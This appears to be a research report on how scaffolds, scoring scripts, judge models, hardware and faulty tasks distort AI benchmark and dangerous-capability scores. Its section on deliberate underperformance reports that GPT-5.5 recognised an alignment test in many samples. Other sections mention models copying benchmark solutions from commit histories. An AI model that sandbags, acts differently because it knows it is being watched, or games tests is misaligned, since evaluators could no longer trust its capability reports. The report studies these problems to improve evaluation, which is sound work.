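In a test of an agent, the scaffold can do much of the task itself. Zhang, Motaali and colleagues (2026) describe an extreme case from their own benchmark, ComtradeBench, in *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks*. The agent has to download trade records page by page from a simulated service that returns errors, duplicate rows and misleading totals, and then submit a clean set. The original scaffold retried failed requests, turned the pages, removed the duplicates and totals, and submitted the result, while the model only filled in a template.

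On one task, run from five random starting points, seven models ranging from GPT-4o-mini to Claude Fable 5 submitted byte-for-byte identical files, and all scored 0.987. On the published leaderboard, a script containing no language model had scored 96.8 out of 100, while agents using Kimi and Claude had each scored 97.5. Running the harness without a model takes little effort and would have exposed the problem immediately.

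The scoring script was also faulty because it graded the submission's format and the agent's own report of what it had done, without comparing the records with the true ones. A file of invented records scored 0.987, the same as the correct file, and an empty file scored 0.648.

Zhang and colleagues then tested each repair alone and both together. With the original scaffold, scoring against the true records still left all seven models tied, now at 1.000. With a slim scaffold that left every decision to the model, the original scoring script gave Llama-3.3-70B 0.523 for submissions that were entirely wrong. The models separated properly only with both repairs in place, so an auditor who changed one layer at a time would have missed most of the differences between them. With both repairs, four models scored 1.000, GPT-4o scored 0.400, and GPT-4o-mini and Llama scored zero.

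The researchers use this case to derive a test of who "owns" a decision. An auditor lists the decisions the benchmark is supposed to measure, such as when to retry a failed request, and then lists the decisions the scaffold leaves to the model. If anything on the first list is missing from the second, the score can't support a claim about the model. The benchmark's developers can either let the model make the missing decisions or relabel the score as the performance of the model and scaffold together.

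An experiment can measure how well models make a decision only if the scaffold leaves that decision to the model and the model's choices vary and affect the result. In an intermediate version of the scaffold, the model's only decision after an error was whether to retry or skip. No model chose to skip in 120 runs, so those runs contain no information about how well models make that decision, and more runs of the same kind wouldn't help.

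If the scaffold in the invented intrusion test scanned the victim's machine and chose the attack itself, the 45% would describe the model and scaffold together. That may still be the right number for a decision about safeguards, since a criminal could use the same scaffold, but the developer couldn't present it as the model's own skill.

Handing everything to the model also creates a problem, because the slim scaffold makes it retype every record in its submission. Llama collected about 83% of the records with the intermediate scaffold but submitted none with the slim one, which looks more like a copying failure than bad judgement. On a task with 750 records, the output limit capped the score at 0.46 however capable the model was.

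The scoring script also changed the outcome of a preregistered experiment. The researchers had predicted that steadily worsening conditions would hurt agents more than constant ones with the same average difficulty. With the original script, the prediction held for GPT-5 by a margin of 0.011, but the effect disappeared when they re-scored the same runs against the true records.

### One model through four scaffolds

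Zhang and colleagues also tested τ-bench, a third-party customer-service benchmark that comes with four scaffolds. They ran three models on the same 15 retail tasks with each scaffold and changed nothing else. GPT-4o's average reward, on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.667 with the tool-calling scaffold and 0.400 with ReAct, a difference of four tasks out of 15. GPT-4o tied with Claude Sonnet 4.6 under one scaffold and came last under another.

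The 0.267 difference is not a very reliable measurement. Each model tried each task once, and the difference isn't statistically significant (p = 0.289). When the researchers reran one combination of model and scaffold unchanged, its score moved from 0.733 to 0.867, a shift half as large as the reported difference. ReAct was the worst scaffold for all three models, and that consistency is better evidence than any single number. The researchers offer the figures only as estimates.

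### GPT-6 Astra's two scores on ARC-AGI-3

A much larger scaffold effect appeared in September 2026 in a test of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. ARC-AGI-3 consists of turn-based puzzle games without instructions, and the score depends on how many actions a player needs compared with people. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives two results from the benchmark's organisers: 62.7% with their Standard harness, at a cost of about $26,000, and 99.9% with their Provider Adapter harness, for about $19,000. (Both are scaffolds in this report's sense.)

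The Standard harness carries forward only the notes that the model chooses to keep, while the Provider Adapter uses OpenAI's features to preserve the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses the conversation when it grows long. The headline scores also come from different levels of reasoning effort, with the Standard harness's 62.7% at "max" and the adapter's 99.9% at "high". At max effort the adapter scores 98.6%, which is about 36 points above the Standard harness. At high effort the gap is 45 points. Even with reasoning set to "none", Astra scores 96.7% through the adapter, well above its best result with the Standard harness.

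OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had already explained the mechanism in July, using an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. It reports that the official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action, so the model had to work out the game again each turn. The harness also dropped the oldest messages once the history passed 175,000 characters. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarized the history instead of deleting old messages, the score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, with about a sixth of the output tokens. OpenAI reports only the combined gain from the two changes. It has an interest in a higher score, but ARC Prize's runs of Astra support the same conclusion.

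Both of Astra's figures are correct, but they measure different things. ARC Prize uses the Standard harness to compare companies' models through the same minimal interface, and it counts deciding what to write down as part of the task, so by the ownership test 62.7% is the figure for the model. The 99.9% measures what Astra can do with the memory features its maker designed for it. ARC Prize now reports both, with labels.

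Comparing models' scores is misleading when the scores come from different harnesses. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many reports, including TNW's own, compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, which came from the Standard harness. Strands Agents, which makes a scaffold, claims 99.95% for Claude Opus 5, compared with 30.16% on the official leaderboard. This is a vendor's claim about its own product, and the comparison is fair only if both runs used the same games.

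### Hardware, time limits and hosting

The machine that runs the test is also a layer of the evaluation, at least when an agent has to install software and run programs. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* (2026) reports that machine set-up can change coding scores by several percentage points, sometimes more than the gap between the top models on a leaderboard. In Anthropic's internal experiments on Terminal-Bench 2.0, scores differed by 6 percentage points between the most and least generous resource allocations (p < 0.01).

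ZenML, a software company that summarised the work, notes that Anthropic's system treated each task's resource specification as both a guaranteed allocation and a hard limit. An agent's program therefore could not exceed the specified memory, even briefly. Another evaluator could treat the same specification as a minimum and let the program finish, and both would report a result for the same task and model.

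Terminal-Bench 4.0 uses Anthropic's method for setting resource limits. Its maintainers ran the tasks with plenty of spare resources and then chose time, processor and memory limits that did not affect the score. Version 4.0 has fewer timeouts and errors than version 3.0, but the limits don't account for all of the improvement because the maintainers also fixed some tasks and removed others.

Chance alone can also produce a difference of up to about six points. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, by Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, reports 60,000 runs of three models and two scaffolds on a set of programming tasks. With nothing changed, a score based on one attempt per task varied by between 2.2 and 6.0 points depending on which attempt counted. Attributing a score difference to hardware therefore requires repeated runs under each set-up.

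Hosting companies' rules can also distort scores. The script for SecEval, another benchmark in the cybersecurity audit, limits answers to five tokens. Microsoft's Azure service, which hosted GPT-5.4 for the audit, requires a limit of at least 16, so it rejected all 2,189 requests. The script stored the error messages as answers, found the letters A to D in some of them, and gave GPT-5.4 a score of 0.3%. With a limit of 16 tokens, the model scored 81.4%.

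Berriche and colleagues also switched off the hosting company's content filters for both commercial models, so that questions about hacking wouldn't cause requests to fail. An outsider whose account doesn't allow this could get a lower score from the same model and wrongly conclude that the developer had exaggerated. Hosts may also differ in numerical precision. Zhang and colleagues ran Llama through two providers that served it at different precision, but it scored zero with both, so the comparison can't show much about how the host affects scores.

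### Deciding which setting is right

Some of these experiments expose indisputable errors, such as grading an error message as an answer. Others measure how much a disputed choice changes the score without settling which choice is right. In one audited benchmark, the model must name the group that carried out an attack, and the scoring script also gives credit for naming a related group. Qwen3.6 scores 62% under that rule and 32% under a strict one. Whether a related group is close enough depends on what the analyst will do with the answer.

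Picking whichever rule gives the higher score doesn't settle a comparison between models, because that rule can differ from one model to another. On RedSage-Bench, Gemma-4 scores 45.7% when a script reads its written answer and 86.6% when the harness compares the probabilities the model assigns to the options. Qwen3.6 scores 85.9% under the first rule and 59.2% under the second, so the choice of rule determines which model ranks higher.

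When a claim is about danger, the threat model can settle some choices about the test setup. OpenAI recommends that its paying developers retain the model's reasoning and condense histories. A claim that a model lacks a dangerous capability, if it covers attackers with that kind of access, therefore has to rest on tests with both features on. A low score from a harness that discards the model's reasoning would be poor evidence for it. If the model's developer hasn't said which attackers and tools its claim covers, it can respond to an outsider's higher score on another scaffold by saying the claim was never about that scaffold.

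## Experiments that change the judge model or the elicitation effort

If the invented intrusion test required written attack plans instead of flags, its score would also depend on the judge model that graded the plans.

### Setting up and checking a judge

An evaluator sets up a judge by writing a prompt that contains the outputs to be judged. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (Chehbouni, Haddou and colleagues, 2025) describes the choices involved. The judge can grade one output at a time, compare two, or rank several. The prompt states the criteria, usually as a rubric, and may include a reference answer. The judge returns a score or label, sometimes with an explanation. For an attack plan, the rubric might require the plan to exploit a flaw that the target really has, and the reference could be the task author's solution.

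A script then has to find the verdict in the judge's reply, so the output format matters too. Biskupski and Kleber (2026), in *Evaluating the Reliability and Fidelity of Automated Judgment Systems*, tried 37 general-purpose models as judges and asked for replies in a simple machine-readable format. They dropped seven models, mostly very small ones, for failing to produce it reliably. Gemini 1.5 Pro also had trouble with the format and often left out closing brackets, but they kept it because of its prominence and changed the extraction script to accept more formatting errors.

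To validate a judge model, evaluators have people grade a sample of the same outputs and compare the two sets of grades. Percentage agreement can be misleading. If the human graders fail 95 of 100 plans, a judge that fails all 100 agrees with them 95% of the time but misses every working plan. Researchers therefore also report coefficients such as Cohen's kappa and Krippendorff's alpha, which correct for chance agreement. A value of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than expected by chance.

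The human grades may be poor as well. Chehbouni and colleagues looked at three papers that tested judges on SummEval, a popular collection of human-graded summaries. One paper gave its judge no definition of "fluency", one made up its own, and the third used the original definition but added irrelevant material. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) used a judge to match recommended titles to a catalogue, and its form for human labellers displayed the judge's verdict. The paper acknowledges that this biases their labels towards the judge's verdict.

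### Replacing the judge

*When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (Yang, Hou and Yang, 2026) kept the graded answers fixed and changed only the judge. The eight judges were four sizes of Alibaba's Qwen3, from 1.7 billion to 32 billion parameters, and four successive releases of MiniMax's M2. Each was tested on four sets of human-labelled answers. On LLMBar, which has 419 pairs of answers chosen to mislead a judge, the smallest Qwen3 was 46.3% accurate and the next size up was 61.7% accurate. But of 18 comparisons between neighbouring models, only two were still significant after correction for multiple testing, and both were between those two Qwen3 models. On another dataset, the largest Qwen3 did slightly worse than the smallest.

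The judges were also sensitive to the order of the answers. Swapping the two answers in each pair changed 32% of the smallest Qwen3 model's verdicts and 14.7% of the newest MiniMax model's. A developer that switches to a newer judge between two model releases therefore can't assume that the scores are comparable. If it has kept the older model's outputs, it can re-score them with the new judge without running the older model again.

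These datasets mostly ask which of two answers is better. When judges assess safety, their agreement depends heavily on the kind of harm. In *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories*, Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues (2026) gave six judges the same responses in six languages and asked six yes-or-no questions about each. One group of 300 prompts concerned automated decisions and advice in regulated fields such as finance, and another 56 concerned violence, crime and similar subjects. The judges' verdicts on whether the English responses were safe matched 92% of the time for the violent and criminal material, with an alpha (agreement corrected for chance) of 0.60. For the regulated advice, they matched 74% of the time, but alpha was −0.04, slightly worse than chance.

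Alpha can be misleadingly low when nearly every verdict is the same, but here the judges really did disagree. Claude Haiku 4.5 was an outlier among the six, calling most of the advice unsafe on the grounds that a language model shouldn't give such advice at all. Individual judges were also inconsistent. Gemini 2.5 Flash's safety verdicts on reworded versions of the same response matched only 78% of the time. The researchers had no human labels, so they couldn't determine which judge was right.

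In *Safety Is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not*, Alloula, Licini and colleagues (2026) give a reason to doubt that a more precise rubric would settle such disagreements. They asked 13 judges to apply safety policies that differed from the usual ones. One policy treated any mention of self-harm as safe and any mention of sexual content as unsafe, while another treated even neutral information about a sensitive subject as unsafe. On a set of 779 examples in four languages, the new policies required the judges to change more than 15% of their verdicts, but on average they changed about 5%. With the standard policy, the judges were just as accurate when the prompt omitted the policy.

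The judges did understand the new definitions to some extent. When the researchers replaced "safe" and "unsafe" with "1" and "2" and removed every mention of safety, the judges followed the revised policies more than twice as well. Validating a judge against human grades under the standard policy would not reveal the problem, because the judge's habits and that policy give the same answers. This matters for dangerous-capability tests, where a rubric may set an unusual standard, such as counting a plan only if it would work on a fully patched machine. Still, Alloula and colleagues mainly tested whether judges could classify requests as safe, and a judge may be more flexible when it grades technical skill.

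Biskupski and Kleber are more favourable, concluding that judges are a viable alternative to human graders for basic quality and security assessments. Their 534 items cover eight tasks, such as spotting instructions for illegal acts or recognising a successful jailbreak (a prompt that gets past a model's safeguards). The best judge, GPT-4o, reached an F1 score of 0.96 out of a maximum of 1. F1 combines the share of the judge's flags that were correct with the share of items needing a flag that it caught. Every combination of model and prompt in the final round gave consistent answers at least 95.5% of the time over five repeated runs.

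These results are compatible with the less favourable ones because most of the tasks concern overt content judged by conventional standards. Vishnubhotla and colleagues found better agreement on such content, and Alloula and colleagues would expect a judge's habits to work well there. The evidence is also limited. One person labelled all the items, and only 34 of them were jailbreaks. The datasets had roughly equal numbers of positive and negative cases, whereas successes may be rare in a dangerous-capability test.

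### What a panel of judges adds

An evaluator who doesn't trust a single judge can use several and take the majority verdict. If five judges are each right 80% of the time and make mistakes independently, the majority is right 94% of the time. But the majority is right only 80% of the time, the same as a single judge, if all five are wrong about the same plans.

Yang and colleagues measured the correlation between errors in different votes, where 0 means the errors are independent and 1 means they are identical. On LLMBar, the correlation was about 0.7 for repeated votes from the same MiniMax judge and at least 0.94 for repeated votes from a Qwen3 judge. Under their statistical model, a correlation of 0.7 would reduce the accuracy of the five-judge panel from 94% to just under 81%. The statistical model predicted the real panels' accuracy to within 2 percentage points, while predictions that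 assumed independence were typically off by 8 or 9. Five votes from the smallest Qwen3 raised accuracy only from 46.3% to 48.2%, but this example is less informative because a judge that is usually wrong has little to gain from voting.

Mixing judges from different companies also helped less than it would have if the judges were independent. If the judges define "safe" differently, a majority vote picks the more common definition. Biskupski and Kleber found that asking a model to review its own verdict made nearly every combination of model and prompt worse.

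Yang and colleagues also had pairs of judges debate their verdicts, which raised accuracy by up to 31.7 points when a weak judge faced a strong one. But their software counted unreadable first-round verdicts as votes for answer A and didn't save the raw replies, so nobody can now tell how much of the gain came from the debate.

### How judge errors can move a score across a threshold

Suppose a developer collects 1,000 attack plans, of which 100 would work, and sets its threshold at a 12% success rate. The judge passes 90% of the working plans (its sensitivity) and fails 95% of the useless ones (its specificity), so it passes 90 working plans and 45 useless ones. The developer reports a success rate of 13.5%, which puts the model over the threshold even though its true rate is 10%.

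*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) gives the general relationship:

observed rate = sensitivity × true rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true rate)

Useless plans outnumber working ones by nine to one here, so a 5% error rate on useless plans affects the reported success rate more than a 10% error rate on working ones. A judge that was right 96% of the time on both kinds would get an F1 score of 0.96 on a balanced dataset, but here it would still report that 13.2% of plans work, when only 10% do. Judges can also report too low a rate. If 60% of the plans worked, the original judge would report 56%.

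Solving the equation for the true rate gives a correction that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978, and which *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends for judge models:

true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

In the example, this is (0.135 + 0.95 − 1) / (0.90 + 0.95 − 1), or 0.085 / 0.85, which is 10%.

To use the correction, the developer needs estimates of sensitivity and specificity, which means having people grade enough working and useless plans. If they grade 100 useless plans and find that the judge wrongly passed five, the 95% interval for its rate of false passes runs from about 2% to 11%. Even if the developer knew the other two figures exactly, the corrected success rate could be anywhere from about 3% to 13%, a range that includes the threshold. With 1,000 useless plans and 50 false passes, the range shrinks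 to roughly 8% to 11%, which is below the threshold. But to find 1,000 useless plans, people would have to grade about 1,100 plans, more than the whole test contains. For a test of this size, it makes more sense for people to grade everything. A validated judge saves work only if the developer uses it on many more outputs.

In the catalogue study, one dataset had only three labelled examples for estimating specificity, and three of its four corrected rates came out below zero. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) points out that a poor judge also makes the correction unstable, because the denominator becomes small. If sensitivity and specificity are both 60%, each one-point error in the observed rate becomes a five-point error in the corrected rate.

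The judge's error rates must also hold for the outputs whose results the developer wants to correct. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used 70 positive and 94 negative examples to estimate how well a judge recognised similar pairs in reviews of scientific papers. The examples came from AI-written reviews, but the researchers also applied the correction to pairs of human reviews. They call the assumption that the error rates carry over plausible but untested. A developer makes the same kind of assumption when it validates a judge on last year's model and then uses that judge on a new one. The assumption may fail if the new model writes useless plans that look much more convincing.

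### Raising the elicitation effort

Judge errors can raise or lower a score, but weak elicitation nearly always lowers it. A developer that makes little effort to elicit a capability is therefore more likely to conclude that the model lacks it.

Evaluators can increase elicitation effort by improving the tools, allowing more attempts and tokens, or fine-tuning the model. They can also test a helpful-only version, which the developer hasn't trained to refuse harmful requests. In a model that has had this training, a refusal may look like a lack of skill, and OpenAI recommends that evaluators report how many samples were affected by refusals. Outsiders usually can't test a helpful-only version unless the developer provides one.

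The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) has measured how token budgets affect models' performance in attacking a simulated corporate network called The Last Ones. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* describes a 32-step attack that starts with reconnaissance and ends with control of the whole network. AISI estimates that the attack would take human experts 20 hours. The network has no active defenders, and the model is not penalized for actions that would set off an alarm, so success there doesn't establish that a model could attack a well-defended company.

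The gain of up to 59% that OpenAI cites is relative and comes from raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens. A model that averaged 10 steps at the smaller budget would reach about 16 at the larger one, which is the average AISI reports for Claude Opus 4.6 with 100 million tokens. For some models, including Claude Opus 4.5, AISI averaged 15 runs up to 10 million tokens but only five beyond that, so part of the change in their averages may come from which runs continued. AISI reports that Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to finish the attack, and that a later checkpoint finished it in six of ten attempts, up from three.

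A score that stops rising with more tokens is also ambiguous. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen et al., 2026), an AISI study, found that three of five models were still improving on The Last Ones at 100 million tokens. The oldest model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, had levelled off at a low score. That may be the model's limit, or it may be the limit of what the model can do with that scaffold.

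The same study tested six Claude and GPT models outside cybersecurity. The researchers gave them larger budgets, summarised the earlier part of long runs, and allowed up to 999 submissions per run. The table shows average gains in points.

| Benchmark | Usual and tested token budget | Gain from larger budget | Gain from repeated submissions | Gain from splitting the budget into ten attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
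| FrontierMath (mathematics) | 1 million to 10 million | 11.7 | 6.4 | 2.8 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64,000 to 5 million | 11.9 | 17.3 | 18.9 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 (command-line tasks) | 7.3 million to 10 million | 1.3 | 10.4 | 6.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (programming) | 16 million to 30 million | 0.3 | 14.4 | 2.8 |
| HealthBench Hard (medicine) | 16,000 to 10 million | 0.3 | 14.2 | 28.3 |

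The gains overlap, so they can't be added together. HealthBench's budget gain is on the benchmark's own scale, while its other two figures treat each answer as a pass or a fail. FrontierMath has only 12 problems here, and its budget gain varied greatly between models. Even so, the small gains are evidence that a tenfold increase in tokens doesn't automatically produce a large improvement, and that an evaluator can't apply the 59% from one cyber range to a biology test.

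Some of the gain from repeated submissions comes from how the researchers score them. A run counts as a success if any submission is right, even when the model gets no feedback and can't identify which one. When the researchers counted only the first or last submission, success rates fell on most benchmarks. On Humanity's Last Exam, further submissions added 25.2 points when the model was told whether each answer was right and 9.3 when it wasn't. McFadyen and colleagues consider such feedback most realistic where something outside the model can check the answer, for example by running code. An intruder can see whether a login worked, but someone with twelve different answers to a biology question may have no quick way to find the right one.

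Splitting a fixed budget across more attempts can also lower scores. On FrontierMath, GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 all did worse with ten short attempts than with one long one. The study used a single simple scaffold, and the researchers regard their results as a lower bound on what more compute can achieve.

### Deliberate underperformance

If a model is sandbagging, more tokens or more runs may not reveal the capability, because the model may hold back every time. An absence claim therefore also assumes that the model tried. Presence claims don't need this assumption, because a model that breaks into a machine must be able to do so.

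According to OpenAI, the outside evaluator Apollo tested this assumption on GPT-5.5 by giving the model reason to believe that high scores might lead the developer to remove its knowledge or block its release. GPT-5.5 still scored 100% on both versions of a question set and 99.6% on another task. But in 52% of these samples, its recorded reasoning contained moderate or stronger signs that it recognised an alignment test, compared with none of the samples without the incentive to score low.

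The model's near-perfect scores suggest that it didn't sandbag, and its awareness of being tested isn't evidence that it did. But a model that recognises a test of its honesty may behave well because it knows it is being tested, so the scores are weaker evidence of what it would do in an ordinary capability test with something at stake. An outsider who had only the answers would have missed this reason for caution.

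### When is elicitation sufficient?

One possible rule is to stop when extra tokens no longer help. McFadyen and colleagues treat a curve as flat if the success rate rises by less than one percentage point for each tenfold increase in tokens. By that measure, all ten models they tested on a set of 71 capture-the-flag challenges were still improving at 50 million tokens. This standard for flatness is strict, because with five runs per challenge, two additional successes between 25 million and 50 million tokens would count as improvement. A flat curve also shows only that one set-up has stopped benefiting from more tokens.

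Another rule is to test the model with the set-up an attacker would use. OpenAI recommends the strongest credible set-up that a capable user would reasonably use, and asks outside evaluators to run at least a baseline of its models through Codex, its coding agent. People will disagree about what is credible and reasonable, and the choice also depends on the evaluator's purpose. According to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*, AISI's researchers said that removing the token cap from some of their cyber tests would push success rates too high to estimate reliably how long a task a model can handle. The cap makes sense for measuring a trend, but a claim that a model lacks a capability, if based on the capped scores, would cover only attackers who stay within the same limit.

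Whoever runs the test usually decides when to stop it. McFadyen and colleagues propose publishing the whole curve of performance against tokens, which would give readers more say. A critic who expects attackers to use 50 million tokens could look up the score at that budget, even if the developer based its verdict on 10 million. A critic who expects them to use a billion would need a longer test, and it is unsettled whether the developer, the critic or a government should pay for it.

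## Audits of published benchmarks and stored run records

Auditors look for unintended faults in benchmarks or sets of runs that people already rely on, whereas experimenters change a layer on purpose. In 2026, OpenAI and the research institute Epoch AI audited three well-known benchmarks that had been in use for ten to nineteen months, and found faults in a large share of the tasks they examined.

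### SWE-bench Verified

SWE-bench consists of programming tasks taken from open-source projects. The model gets a description of a reported problem and the project's code from before the fix, and has to write a fix that passes hidden tests. Many tasks in the first version were unfair, so OpenAI had engineers review 1,699 of the benchmark's tasks, with three engineers per task, and kept 500. It published the result in *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* on 13 August 2024. The score also had a role in safety decisions, because OpenAI treated the ability to do software engineering independently as a key component of its Medium risk level for model autonomy.

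Eighteen months later, OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reported faults that the three-engineer review had missed. The best published score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, and OpenAI wanted to know whether the models or the tasks were responsible. It selected 138 problems that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 runs and had at least six engineers review each one. They found serious faults in 82 of the problems (59.4%).

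In 35.5% of the audited problems, the tests require one particular implementation. One test file imports a function called `get_annotation`, which the task description never mentions, so a working fix that uses another name fails. In another 18.8%, the tests check for things the description leaves out. For example, one description covers a single bug, but the tests also cover two others that the project's programmers fixed at the same time. OpenAI's summary attributes the whole 59.4% to tests that reject correct solutions, but its breakdown puts the remaining 5.1 points in a miscellaneous group.

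OpenAI also found that models remembered some of the tasks, a fault that raises scores. To test for this, it had GPT-5 question three models from different companies about each task for up to 15 turns. All three could reproduce the original fix or the exact wording of the description for some tasks. GPT-5.2 had also solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one of them, the tests require a parameter that the description doesn't explicitly ask for, and in its recorded reasoning the model recalled roughly which version of the software introduced that parameter.

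The tasks, tests and reference fixes were public, so any group with enough engineers could have found the overly strict tests. The recorded reasoning was less accessible, because OpenAI normally hides it from customers.

The 59.4% doesn't apply to all 500 problems, because OpenAI had picked the ones that o3 struggled with. The 82 faulty problems are 16.4% of the full set, and this is a minimum. The other 362 may include tasks whose tests are so weak that a wrong fix passes, and this selection would tend to miss them because o3 would appear to have solved them. If the 82 can't be solved without inside knowledge, a model without it could score at most 83.6%, and the best published score was already close to that.

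### SWE-bench Pro

OpenAI recommended that developers switch to SWE-bench Pro, a harder set of the same kind that Scale AI's *SWE-Bench Pro* (2025) had introduced on 19 September 2025. The day after OpenAI's recommendation, a LessWrong forum post, *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, asked people not to switch. The post's author had audited 100 randomly chosen tasks, with Claude doing at least part of the analysis, and found that many tests barely checked the requested feature. One task is to let people register with an invitation and no email address, but both of its tests supply an email address. Another task took its tests from a version of the project with a bug, so a correct solution fails. A commenter who had audited the full set estimated that 15% to 24% of the tasks were unsolvable. They had reported this in the benchmark's code repository and received no reply.

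OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reached a similar conclusion in July 2026, about ten months after the benchmark's release. An automated filter read the instructions, the tests and the models' attempts at 731 public tasks, and flagged 286. AI agents then investigated each flagged task, and a researcher made the final judgement. In a separate review, five engineers examined the flagged tasks. The agents' review found 200 broken tasks (27% of the 731) and the engineers' review found 249 (34%). OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken and has retracted its recommendation of the benchmark.

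The 445 unflagged tasks got no human review, so the estimate counts them all as sound. As a share of all tasks, SWE-bench Pro looks much worse than its predecessor, with about 30% broken against at least 16%. The published figures of 30% and 59.4% give the opposite order because they use different denominators.

The top score on SWE-bench Pro is also suspiciously high. The engineers considered weak tests the main fault in 9.4% of the tasks, and most of the other broken tasks had strict tests or prompts that were vague or misleading. An honest model that failed all of those other broken tasks could score at most about 75%, but the best model scored 80.3%, so it must have passed at least 36 or so of them. A capable model might guess what the tests require from the habits of the project's programmers, but it might also have copied solutions. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30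 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, the company Artificial Analysis had already dropped the benchmark from its rankings after finding models taking solutions from the projects' commit histories.

The outsider's post was right about the benchmark months before OpenAI agreed, and anyone could check its claims. But there is no sign that the post changed OpenAI's mind. The tasks were easy to audit, but contesting OpenAI's recommendation still depended on OpenAI deciding to review it.

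### FrontierMath

Outsiders could examine far less of FrontierMath, Epoch AI's set of very hard mathematics problems, because nearly all of the problems are private. It appeared in November 2024, and Live Science's *Mathematicians devised novel problems to challenge advanced AIs' reasoning skills* reported that the best models solved 2% of it. On 11 May 2026, a notice in Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* announced that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. A human review followed, and Epoch AI released a new version on 12 June. *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* lists 135 corrected problems and 12 removed ones, which together make up 42% of the original 350.

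Only twelve FrontierMath problems are public. OpenAI funded the benchmark, and Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* states that OpenAI owns 300 of the questions and can see the statements and solutions of all but 50. For the hardest tier, which Epoch AI added later, its *FrontierMath Tier 4* reports that OpenAI has access to 28 of the 48 private problems. So for most of the benchmark, only Epoch AI and OpenAI, whose own models it ranks, could check the answers. Privacy does help by keeping the problems out of training data, which SWE-bench Verified's problems had entered.

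| | SWE-bench Verified | SWE-bench Pro | FrontierMath |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time in use before the audit's result | 18 months | 10 months | 19 months |
| Who could inspect the tasks | Anyone | Anyone, for the 731 public tasks | Epoch AI, and OpenAI for most of them |
| How the auditors chose tasks for human review | 138 that o3 didn't solve consistently | 286 that an automated filter flagged | Review of the whole set, starting with AI flags |
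| Published rate | 59.4% of the 138 | About 30% of 731 | 42% of 350 |
| Faulty share of the whole set | At least 16% | About 30%, if the unflagged tasks are sound | 42%, plus any errors the review missed |

These faults probably survived so long partly because models were weak. When a model solves 2% of the problems, a wrong reference answer hardly ever matters, since the model would have failed anyway. The faults begin to show when good models stop improving for no obvious reason. This is a problem for dangerous-capability tests, because a developer needs a low score to support an absence claim, and such faults are hardest to notice when scores are low.

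An evaluator can check a task by running its author's solution through the test. This would have exposed the dead web servers in the invented intrusion test, but not the overly strict tests in SWE-bench, which were written around the reference fix and so always pass it. To find those, someone has to solve the task independently, or read the tests and consider what other solutions should pass.

### Checking tasks automatically

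Having six engineers read every task is out of reach for most outsiders, and AI agents may be able to do much of the reading. Wang, Bianchi and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models*, describe a tool that needs only a benchmark's name and the address of its data or code. One agent downloads the files and sorts each task into a standard list of parts, including the instructions, the reference solution, the test environment and any recorded runs. A second agent, running Claude Opus 4.7, then reads those files with the same rubric for every benchmark. It looks for three kinds of mismatch:

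- The instructions omit or contradict something that the scoring requires.
- The environment lacks something that the instructions assume. A task might tell the agent to inspect a project's history with the program git, for example, on a machine where git isn't installed.
- The scoring rejects right answers, accepts wrong ones or relies on an incorrect reference answer.

For each fault, the agent gives a severity rating, the files that support the finding, an explanation and a suggested repair. A fault counts as major if it makes the task unsolvable.

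Wang and colleagues ran the tool on 34,285 tasks from 168 benchmarks, and it reported a major fault in 25.7% of the tasks. The rate was 14.1% for coding benchmarks and 42.2% for safety and alignment benchmarks, the highest of nine fields. About half of the faults in the safety set concerned scoring. The researchers link this to the judge models and complicated rubrics that such benchmarks often use.

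These are rates of flagged tasks, and some of the flags are wrong. Human reviewers checked 56 of the major findings and judged 73% correct, or 91% counting those that were partly correct. To estimate how many faults the tool misses, the researchers used repairs that the maintainers of Terminal-Bench 2 had proposed without seeing the tool's findings. The tool had found 14 of the 21 separate faults covered by those repairs, or 17 counting partial matches.

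False alarms make the flagged rate too high and missed faults make it too low. The correction is simple:

true share = flagged share × precision / recall

Precision is the share of flags that are correct, and recall is the share of real faults that the tool flags. With the strict figures, correcting 25.7% for false flags and missed faults gives 25.7% × 0.73 / 0.667, or about 28%, so the two errors nearly cancel out. This isn't a sound estimate for the 168 benchmarks, because the precision and recall come from different benchmarks and different versions of the auditor, and precision is measured per finding rather than per task. The human-checked sample came from 12 prominent benchmarks, and the tool could easily do worse on the safety set.

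Wang and colleagues also compared audits with and without run records on eight benchmarks. The auditor that read the records found more tasks with major faults. On average, the auditor without them caught only 53% of the major faults that the records helped to reveal. People checked 25 major findings from the audit with records on SWE-bench Verified and found 92% of them correct. A developer that publishes its tasks but keeps its run records private therefore withholds much of what an auditor needs.

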